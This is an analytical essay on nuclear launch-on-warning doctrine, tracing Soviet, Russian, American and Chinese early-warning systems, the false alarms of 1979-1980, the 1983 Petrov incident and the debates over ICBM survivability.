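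Blair (1993) gave a more alarming description, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and run what he called a doomsday machine. In an exercise he described, the General Staff began by activating it with a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. Blair also wrote that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, whatever people believed about their presidents' control of them. This conflicts with Podvig's claim that only the political leadership could authorise the preliminary command. Both could be right if the military had the physical means to send the command but no authority to do so. If Blair was right about the codes, military discipline prevented an unauthorised command, whereas Podvig's account credits the system's design.

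### Launch from under attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move from deep second strike to launch from under attack. The first warheads to arrive, perhaps from submarines, would prove that an attack was under way, and the Soviet Union would have to launch its missiles before later warheads destroyed them.

This required missiles that could take off during a nuclear attack. Engineers hardened every part of the force so that an ICBM could launch even after warheads had hit the silos next to it. Khromov said the programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

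Podvig writes that early warning became more important during this change, though the procedure still did not require an immediate response to an alarm. Oko went on combat duty in 1982, just as the military was preparing to retaliate sooner, which makes it hard to treat the Soviet Union as a simple counterexample to the absorption claim. Under launch from under attack, leaders had only the time between the first explosions and the destruction of the silos, a deadline they had not faced under deep second strike.

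Oko did not necessarily cause the change. Soviet planners had worried little about their silos because American missiles were inaccurate, and they would have worried more as American accuracy improved. The money also went largely into hardening, which a country planning to launch its missiles before impact would have needed much less.

### The evidence for launch on warning

Two of the remarks usually cited against Podvig were made before the Soviet Union had any early-warning system in service. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, head of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, talked to an American official, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, about the threat the SS-9 missile posed to Minuteman. According to the National Security Archive, Arbatov saw little to worry about, because either side, if warned of an attack, "would simply empty out its silos by launching a counter-strike at once". Sonnenfeldt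 wondered whether this was existing doctrine.

It could hardly have been, since the first two radars did not enter service until August 1970. Arbatov was also an academic trying to calm American fears about a Soviet missile. He may have been describing what he thought any sensible government would do, or what he wanted Washington to believe.

The second remark came from an official with more authority, Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator at the SALT talks. In April 1970 he said that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles from their silos before enemy missiles hit. Gerard Smith then asked whether anyone should plan to fire missiles based on signals that might be wrong. The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present. He told an American general that the American, "as a military man", ought to know the answer, and later suggested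 that American military manuals assumed launch on warning.

Semenov's statement shows that Soviet officials understood launch on warning and were willing to use it in an argument. They were discussing a ban on multiple warheads at the time, and a side that can launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit has less to fear from such warheads. Ogarkov's complaint was about American practice and, if anything, suggests that Soviet officers thought the United States would launch on warning, which would have given them a reason to prepare to do the same.

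The Carter-era intelligence is stronger evidence because it concerned equipment rather than talk. Brzezinski told the president that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes, even from its normal state of readiness. Missile guidance systems depend on gyroscopes that take time to spin up, and earlier reports had found that only a small part of the force kept them running all the time. Brzezinski thought the new intelligence fitted Soviet efforts to improve early warning.

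Podvig told the Archive that the three minutes were plausible. He said a missile that had just survived a nuclear strike would pause for 90 seconds and then need 60 seconds to launch. But he thought the Soviet Union might not have deployed missiles with constantly spinning gyroscopes until the early 1980s, in which case the intelligence was premature or exaggerated.

*The logic of accidental nuclear war* (Blair, 1993) argued that both superpowers' command systems had evolved towards launch on warning, relying on sensors of doubtful quality. Blair had talked to Russian officers who had served on missile crews and submarines, and to other experts. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, he wrote that the safety features of the Soviet command system often exceeded American standards. He worried instead that the leaders and command posts were so vulnerable that waiting would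 seem impossible in a crisis.

### Readiness and plans

A missile that can launch within three minutes is useful for a first strike, for launch on warning and for launch from under attack. Launch from under attack may need the speed most, because the order comes only after the first warheads have landed. We therefore cannot determine from the intelligence which of the three the Soviet military had in mind. Missiles that took an hour to prepare would have ruled out launch on warning, but having quick missiles does not show that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, just as having Minuteman did not show that the United States planned to under McNamara.

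The timing of the satellites also counts against Brzezinski's inference. When he wrote to Carter, the Oko satellites were still in experimental orbits and could not see the American missile bases. If 70 per cent of the force really was that ready, it reached that readiness before the satellites could have warned of an attack from those bases.

Western analysts were also suspicious because the Soviet Union put most of its effort in the 1970s into large silo missiles with multiple warheads. These were tempting targets, so building them seemed to make sense only for a first strike or a launch on warning. But according to Podvig's history of the "small civil war", the commission wanted several warheads on each missile because it expected to lose most of the missiles. American analysts had no access to that history in the 1970s, and the Soviet government did not try to explain its procedures to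 Washington.

Podvig's evidence has weaknesses too. He calls the record of Soviet accidents and false alarms fragmentary, and much of what he says about procedure comes from interviews with Khromov and from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet command-and-control officer. Such men knew what the system was supposed to do, but they are less reliable guides to what frightened leaders would have done with it. People who helped build a dangerous system may also prefer to remember it as cautious. Blair's launch officers, by contrast, knew how fast they had trained to fire but not what had to happen in Moscow first.

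*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) also collects interviews, conducted for the Pentagon, with senior officers including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and General Andrian Danilevich. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) recounts one general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When his officers asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" It is unclear from this account whether he was meant to push the button before or after the American missiles exploded, but nobody who saw his reaction would have wanted a plan that required him to decide instantly.

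Podvig's account has also changed. In 2002 he wrote that the 1972 plan aimed at a warning system good enough for a launch-on-warning option. A year later he wrote that the system was never intended to provide a genuine launch-on-warning capability. He had partly reconciled the two claims by distinguishing the stated goal of complete coverage from the more modest system the government paid for. Even so, the government probably wanted to keep the option open, since it approved the plan soon after rejecting launch on warning.

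Western writers often translate the Russian phrase *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. Khromov said that it meant a strike ordered after the first explosions, and that a launch before any impact was called *vstrechnyy udar*. Some Russian statements that Western analysts took as admissions of launch on warning may therefore have described launch from under attack.

Podvig and Blair agree that the Soviet Union could have launched on warning by the 1980s. They disagree about whether it planned to, and the answer depends partly on why it had earlier decided against it. The National Security Archive suggests that Soviet officials at first ruled it out because their sensors were not good enough. If that was the main obstacle, better sensors would have removed it, and we would expect the gradual shift that Blair describes. The reasons Podvig gives were more lasting, because the radars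 stayed where they were and a small surviving force was still enough.

His account explains more of what the Soviet Union built. Preparing missiles to launch while warheads explode around them is an expensive precaution for a country that plans to launch before the warheads arrive. The satellites also could not detect missiles launched from submarines, which is hard to explain if launch on warning was the main plan, since those missiles could reach Moscow first. On this evidence, launch on warning was probably an option that Soviet leaders kept but did not rely on. A good set of General Staff documents could still overturn that judgement.

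### What Russia says now, and what it can detect

Russia has since put something close to launch on warning in writing. Its 2010 and 2014 military doctrines, as Ryabikhin quotes them, allowed nuclear use in response to weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. A June 2020 policy document added a condition, the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. The November 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 document says that the incoming weapons must be nuclear.

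Podvig accepts that the wording clearly allows a launch based only on sensor data. He doubts that it describes the preferred plan, since the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, as with Reagan's directive. He thinks the reasons for the old procedure still hold and that the procedure is probably much the same. He acknowledges that this is an inference, and the published text is now evidence against it.

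A fire at the control centre in May 2001 left Russia without any warning satellites for almost four months. In 2003 Podvig wrongly thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to warn it of an attack. *Early warning*, a page on his website, lists 11 radars of the new Voronezh type as operational in 2026, at eight sites. One of them is at Yeniseysk, near where the illegal Krasnoyarsk radar once stood. The list includes two at Armavir in southern Russia, although Ukrainian drones struck that site in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both.

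The satellites have fared worse. Russia had lost all its warning satellites by February 2015 and launched the first of a new type that November, according to headlines in the same website's *Blog archive*. It has launched six of the new type in total. On 28 December 2025, Podvig reported that only one still seemed to be working. The Ukrainian outlet NV, in *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), put the minimum for a working system at four. On 1 January 2026, Podvig wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet", and his website now lists four as possibly operational that month. Four could watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

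Russia therefore had no working warning satellites for most of 2015, and it may have come close to having none again ten years later. Lack of money and technical problems could explain both gaps, but a government that counted on launching before impact would have had strong reasons to avoid them. If the satellites fail again, the "reliable data" in the 2024 text would have to come from radars alone, which give later warning, and there would be no second kind of sensor to check them against.

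## What happened to the warning time in real false alarms?

In 1979, American warning officers had a second kind of sensor to check the first against, which Russian officers lacked for most of 2015. In 1979 and 1980, computers falsely showed American officers several large Soviet attacks. The officers did not know at first that the warnings were false, so their actions over the next few minutes are the best available evidence of how people use warning time.

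### Nearly 4,000 conferences in 18 months

NORAD judged warnings together with three other command posts: SAC's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and a backup for the Pentagon in Maryland. When something unusual appeared, their duty officers opened a missile display conference by telephone. If an attack seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and some forces began to protect themselves. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

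Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the alarms, gave the official counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, mostly because a sensor had picked up something harmless. They held another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or roughly two a week, about detected objects that might have threatened North America. There were only four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months.

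Two of the four false alarms began with real objects. In one, the incident that so disturbed Odom, a single radar in Oregon reported a submarine missile with high confidence on 3 October 1979. Odom thought the rules technically required the duty officer to bring in Brown and Brzezinski, but the officer held off because no second radar had detected the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing. Meanwhile, Odom was wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a decision. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the report to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

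On the evening of 14 March 1980, Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. NORAD's computers first calculated that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened. The president's airborne command post began to roll as the conference opened. Five minutes later, the officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

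### 9 November 1979

The other two conferences began with computer errors. On 9 November 1979, according to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was to test new software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack got onto the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them apparently from submarines.

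The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Brown described what followed in a report to Carter, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not have happened in a real attack. The DSP satellites and the radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had not detected any submarine missiles. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

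According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded at that point that an attack was under way, but this contradicts both of the other accounts, and the word "no" was probably left out by mistake. NORAD took only six or eight minutes, but OTA thought a submarine-launched missile could reach Washington in five to ten. If the missiles had been real, the first might have landed before NORAD finished its formal assessment.

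NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president or the secretary of defense. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown told Carter that none had. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown had the best access to the facts and wrote within two weeks of the alarm, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

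The most famous story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for a second call to confirm the launch and its targets. In that call, he heard that there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems were not reporting any launches.

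The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June, when the alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. The figure of 2,200 missiles also fits June, because that fault put twos where there should have been zeros. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. He heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so one of them may have combined the two alarms. If the story is broadly right, Brzezinski spent the first minutes checking the report and preparing to retaliate, and Carter would have had only the remaining time to decide.

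### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending out.

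On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup command post's display showed 9,000, but nobody reacted. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The table follows the reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which is based on official papers that disagree on some details.

| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
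|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2 | | SAC sent its alert crews to start their engines |
| 3–4 | SAC: display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon: 220 ICBMs, shortly afterwards, all "already impacted" | Pentagon opened a missile display conference |
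| 24 | | Pentagon upgraded it to a threat assessment conference |
| 29 | | NORAD formally ruled out an attack |
| 32–33 | | Conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that staff at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in a way that made no sense for a real attack, and they differed from one command post to another. One screen showed that 220 warheads had already landed, which probably also helped staff recognize the error.

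They still took half an hour to finish. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no reasonable explanation for the upgrade. He thinks officers kept working through their checklists because the lists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted.

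The upgrade also set aircraft moving. According to Pacific Command's history for 1980, its airborne command post took off within seven minutes. If the seven minutes began when the Pentagon upgraded the conference, the plane took off at minute 31, two minutes after NORAD had ruled out an attack. One of Podvig's sources puts the take-off five minutes earlier, but Hart and Goldwater also place it after NORAD's decision.

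On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. SAC again sent crews to start their engines. This time the Pentagon opened a display conference within two minutes, NORAD gave its formal "no" a minute and a half later, and nobody called a threat assessment conference. SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first false display, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

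### Checking and preparing at the same time

These alarms are evidence against the strong version of the absorption claim. Officers used the warning time to compare sources and stand down, and there is no sign in the published accounts that anyone proposed launching missiles.

Officers usually recognized the alarms as false within a few minutes, so the 15 minutes that BMEWS provided would have been long enough. Satellites helped mainly by giving the officers independent evidence. A Soviet missile that radar could detect should already have appeared on a satellite display, so if the satellite was working and showed nothing, there was probably no missile.

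This check worked in November and June because the faults were in NORAD's computers and not in the sensors. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, the newer radars that looked for submarine missiles, but they received BMEWS data only through NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs that BMEWS had supposedly detected, its officers could look for matching launches in the satellite data but could not check the BMEWS radars directly. They would have had less data to compare if a satellite had produced the false report, or if an attack had already destroyed some of the radars.

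SAC's preparations are weaker evidence for absorption than they seem. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), his report on the June alarms, that SAC started its bombers' engines even on data it knew to be ambiguous, so that the bombers could survive. They would have needed to escape even if the United States had planned to ride out an attack before retaliating. Crews also ran to their planes while duty officers checked the data, so the preparations did not shorten the check. The danger was that preparations could continue after the reason for them had gone, as in SAC's long alert on 6 June.

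Officials then slowed the reaction. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. On 12 and 27 June the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. A Pentagon memorandum about the interim procedures, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), became public in January 2025 with the details of the procedures still blacked out. If the strong version held everywhere, we would not expect the military to add a check that used up some of its warning time.

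The alarms were dangerous partly because a prompt launch was available, so a president who believed a false report could have started a war. SIOP-5D, with its launch-under-attack option, had taken effect two days before the Oregon radar's false report, so the option was in the war plan during all four threat assessment conferences. A president might have become involved quickly. Under a White House notification table, a threat assessment conference would turn into a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD rated its confidence in an attack as medium or high. Blair argued that adding the launch option had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress.

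Odom drew a similar conclusion after the June alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to get a commission to investigate NORAD. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack and respond at a time the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were probably right about missiles, since no alarm had reached the stage that would bring in the president, but GAO's description fits the bombers and command aircraft better.

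### September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer processing data from the Oko satellites signalled an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, found no equipment fault, but the visual picture from the sensors did not confirm the launches, and he reported the alarm as false. In the standard account, this decision prevented a nuclear war. Petrov reasoned that a surprise American attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable.

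Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The computer's alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, so Petrov was not the only person who could have stopped it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that its officers were ready to believe this one. If they had believed it, Soviet leaders following their procedure would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come.

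Earlier Soviet alarms fit this reading. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The programme simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

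Podvig's argument is convincing as long as leaders followed the procedure, but unlocking the missiles during the tense autumn of 1983 would have removed one barrier to a launch. Petrov also had weaker evidence than the Americans. The visual picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, and radars on the Soviet border could not have detected ICBMs so early in their flight, so he had to rely more on his judgement of what an American attack would look like.

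### What quiet times leave out

No president or general secretary had to decide anything during these alarms, because staff dismissed them first. The alarms are good evidence of how duty officers used the warning time, but not of how a leader would have. A leader would probably have joined the conference only if the staff had failed to disprove the report, and would then have had less time and a more convincing warning.

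There are also too few alarms to give a reliable failure rate. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the United States had had seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's confidence in an attack had been "no" every time. White House staff in 1969 put BMEWS alone at 40 to 50 false reports a year, so the count of seven clearly leaves out many minor errors. Until June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

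Most of the alarms also came when nobody expected an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Scott Sagan thought that officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time and he still judged it correctly, but he was one man, and the system reported only a handful of missiles. A false report of 1,400 missiles during something like the Cuban missile crisis would have been much harder to judge.

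Officers who are good at dismissing false alarms might also dismiss a real one. Brown worried that repeated errors would lead to this, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. We can't tell from the alarms of 1979 and 1980, because all of them were false.

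## Did better warning cause launch on warning, or only permit it?

The satellites that helped officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also strengthened the case for launching missiles before incoming ones hit. It is harder to establish whether the satellites caused anyone to adopt launch on warning, because in the same years Soviet missiles became more accurate, American launch crews became faster, and schemes for protecting silos became more expensive. Comparing forces that had the same warning but used it differently helps.

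### The cases side by side

| Force | Warning available | Could it survive an attack? | Speed of launch | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American silos, 1962–70 | About 15 minutes, from radar | Officials thought so, with growing doubts by 1970 | Missile under a minute; crews 6 to 11 minutes | No plan to launch on warning |
| American silos, from 1971 | 27 to 30 minutes, from satellites | Increasingly doubtful | Crews about 3 minutes by 1972, according to Blair | Drills for launch on warning; an option in the war plan from 1979 |
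| American bombers | Same as the silos | Only if they took off in time | 11 to 15 minutes to get airborne | Take off on warning, attack only on a second order |
| American submarines at sea | Same as the silos | Yes | Quick, but with no need to hurry | Ride-out; SAC added them to the launch option in the 1980s |
| Soviet silos, 1970s | Border radars from 1970; satellites still experimental | Planners expected enough to survive | Disputed; perhaps 3 minutes for much of the force | Deep second strike |
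| Soviet silos, 1980s | Border radars and, from 1982, satellites | Less certain | About 3 minutes | Launch from under attack (Podvig) or launch on warning (Blair) |

The six cases come from two rivals that watched each other closely, so they are not independent. They are better at showing that a supposed cause was not enough by itself than at proving what the real cause was.

The most useful comparison is among American bombers, silo missiles and submarines, because one set of sensors served all three. On the same satellite report, bombers would take off, silo crews would prepare to fire, and submarines at sea could wait. If warning alone had determined the posture, all three forces should have ended up with the same one. They differed in whether they could be destroyed while waiting and whether they could be recalled after launch. Only the silo missiles were both vulnerable to attack and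 impossible to recall.

The idea of launching on warning is also older than the sensors. In May 1958, more than two years before the first BMEWS station began operating, State Department official Robert Fearey considered when Washington would have time to consult London before using nuclear weapons. In one of his four cases, sensors had detected an attack that had not yet arrived. He thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. The National Security Archive infers from his memo that even civilian officials assumed launch on warning would be possible and necessary.

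Faster crews could have given a president some minutes to decide even without satellites, but only satellites could supply an early report from a second kind of sensor. That report weakened the oldest objection to launching on warning, which was that a radar might be wrong.

### Silos, missiles and target lists

The timing of the debate in Washington matches fear for the silos better than it matches the arrival of satellites. McNamara turned down both MIDAS and launch on warning while the silos seemed safe. Officials began to take launch on warning seriously around 1970, when they no longer expected the silos to stay safe. Nearly everyone who defended it at the time based their case on Minuteman's vulnerability.

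But Blair's crew was practising launch on warning by 1972–74, some years before the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of the silos, so the drills were not a response to an existing danger. SAC may have been preparing for a threat it expected, and its worry about pindown had already given it another reason to prepare in 1968.

A government that fears for its missiles has to do something, but it also doesn't have to launch them on warning. The first American ICBMs were much more exposed than Minuteman, and the government replaced them with missiles in hardened silos. Two decades later, the Soviet Union faced more accurate American missiles and, according to Podvig, spent money to make its own missiles able to launch during an attack.

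Launch on warning required fast missiles, but they did little more to bring it about, since the United States had Minuteman for years before it planned to launch it early. The time crews needed to carry out a launch order is better evidence. The Air Force let it grow from six minutes to 11, which a service organised around launch on warning would hardly have done. If Blair is right that crews needed only three minutes by 1972, the Air Force reversed that increase just as the warning satellites were arriving. That timing is about the best evidence that better warning caused launch on warning, although SAC had wanted faster procedures since 1968.

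War plans full of urgent targets can explain a difference between the two countries, but not a change in the 1970s, because the American list existed throughout. According to the National Security Archive, American planners began marking Soviet installations as "time urgent" as soon as the Soviet Union started to build a nuclear weapons complex. The label covered air defences, nuclear command centres, and missile and air bases. Soviet planners who were content to hit 80 targets could lose most of their launchers and still wait, while American planners had a much longer list and had to give up a target for every missile they lost.

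The list also explains why SAC added submarines to the launch option in the 1980s. It is a weaker explanation for the option's first version, in 1979, because that version was aimed largely at empty silos, which there was no urgency to hit.

### Nine ways to protect a missile

American officials also looked hard for ways to protect ICBMs without launching them early. In September 1981, *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981) described nine proposals for Congress, one of which was to plan to launch the missiles on warning. Under the others, Congress could decide that the missiles were not really vulnerable, or give them up and rely on bombers and submarines. It could hide the new MX missile among thousands of shelters or among a smaller number, defend it with anti-ballistic missiles, carry it on aircraft, or put it in small submarines. It could also spread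 the risk across several kinds of weapon, perhaps including a smaller ICBM.

Launch on warning fit poorly with declared policy, which was to build forces able to absorb an attack and still retaliate, but it was attractive because it could be ready soon. Medalia judged that only two proposals could technically protect the ICBMs in the near term: launch on warning and "dust defense", the scheme for buried nuclear weapons that RAND had also studied. OTA did not expect any MX basing scheme to protect a substantial number of missiles much before the end of the 1980s.

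The main alternative was to move missiles among many shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. President Carter had wanted 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. OTA calculated that if the Soviet Union kept adding warheads at its recent rate, the scheme would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Construction might make thousands of square miles of rangeland unproductive. By September 1981 the leading proposal had shrunk to 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, which Medalia thought would do very poorly against a determined attack.

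Some of the support for launch on warning in Congress came from people with reasons to dislike the shelters. The two senators Medalia cites as asking for another look at launch on warning were Jake Garn of Utah and Paul Laxalt of Nevada. The House committee responsible for public lands recommended better command and intelligence systems, which would have made launch on warning easier. In May 1981 the Senate voted $31.2 million for an optical sensor that its advocates promoted on the same grounds. In these cases, the desire to launch on warning led politicians to ask for better warning.

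Putting the MX on aircraft instead of in silos could have given the president hours rather than minutes to decide whether to launch it. The planes would have taken off at the first report of an attack, as SAC's bombers did. If the Soviet Union had then destroyed the airfields where they could refuel, OTA estimated that the president would have had five or six hours before he had to launch the missiles or lose them.

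Building up to 4,600 airfields for refuelling would have given more time, but it would have cost $10 billion to $30 billion, and OTA thought the Soviet Union could eventually have threatened those airfields too. Keeping the planes in the air all the time, so that they did not depend on warning, would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion, including ten years of operation.

Cost does not explain every rejection. OTA thought small submarines would be highly survivable, almost as effective as land bases, and about as expensive as Carter's shelters. The Air Force opposed them anyway, and the Navy was not interested. According to Medalia, some people believed the Navy saw them as a threat to its Trident submarine programme. OTA also expected the submarines to be late, since shipyards were already behind schedule.

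By then the SIOP had contained a launch-under-attack option for two years, so the MX debate cannot explain why planners added it. The debate does help explain why the option stayed in the plan, although Brown's officials had called it an interim measure. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, where they were no safer than the missiles they replaced.

### Without the satellites

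If DSP had failed as the early MIDAS flights did, would American leaders have waited? The nearest real example is the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which planned to ride out an attack when its radars gave late warning and it had no useful satellites. But Soviet planners also believed that enough of their missiles would survive, while by 1979 the American government was very worried about its silos. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence of what American leaders would have done.

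The alternative might have been to strike first. The first SIOP, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, already included an option to pre-empt a Soviet attack, which depended on strategic warning and so did not need a satellite that could detect launches. Nitze's 1970 list of remedies for vulnerable silos also included a first-strike capability. Without a credible way to save Minuteman after a Soviet launch, planners would have had more reason to consider firing it first.

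Presidents had a strong reason to resist pre-emption. In one of his last recorded statements on nuclear strategy, Kennedy said that it was "not possible for us". The National Security Archive reports that he had just heard a briefing in which estimated American casualties reached 30 million, higher than any figure he had heard before. Soviet forces grew much larger over the next 15 years, which should have made pre-emption even less attractive. A president would probably have kept refusing to strike first in peacetime, but in a crisis, if he expected to lose the silos in any exchange, the argument for going first would have been harder to dismiss.

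Delegating the decision in advance is a less convincing alternative, because the United States did it anyway. Some senior commanders already had authority to act if they could not reach the president. The main reason was that a submarine missile might kill him within ten minutes, and satellites did little to reduce that danger.

Launching on radar alone was also possible, and would have been worse. SAC wanted to launch on warning before it had satellites, and with fast crews a president would have had a few minutes to decide. But without satellites, the officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have had less evidence that their screens were wrong.

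Without warning satellites, civilian leaders might have refused to approve launch on warning, as their predecessors had in the 1960s. The United States would most likely have planned to ride out an attack before retaliating for some years longer, then either spent more on the alternatives of 1981 or settled for launch on warning with poorer evidence. Satellites therefore made launch on warning easier to accept and less dangerous.

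### China buys warning for a purpose

China did without early warning for much longer. It stored its warheads separately from its missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to a Princeton University seminar announcement. The traditional Chinese view was that a country able to strike back after an attack did not need early warning (Cheng, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, 2025). In 1960, Gerard Smith had argued much the same about NATO's missiles.

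China's force has since grown quickly, from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 by late 2026. Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that Chinese leaders acted above all from fear that the United States could destroy most of their missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. They still have reason to worry, according to Chinese military researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which these researchers expressed that fear about AI. It must apply mainly to mobile missiles, since silos are easy to find.

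The Pentagon believes that China wants to be able to launch before an attack lands, a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably confirm the alert. China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles, and in December 2024 it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch on warning would require.

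Those satellites would give China almost as much notice of an attack from Montana as DSP gave the United States. But Hans Kristensen, a specialist on nuclear arsenals whom Cheng quotes, expected the posture to allow "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact". He may have been thinking of submarine-launched missiles, or he may have expected the other steps to use up the rest, as they did in the American time budgets.

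Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had the sensors, alert forces and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but did not appear to have adopted it. Cheng thinks China is "likely adopting" the posture, but does not know how many silos it will cover, how much confirmation it will require or whether anyone below the top leadership will be able to order a launch. She expects Xi Jinping to be reluctant to delegate because he has centralised power and doubts the military's reliability.

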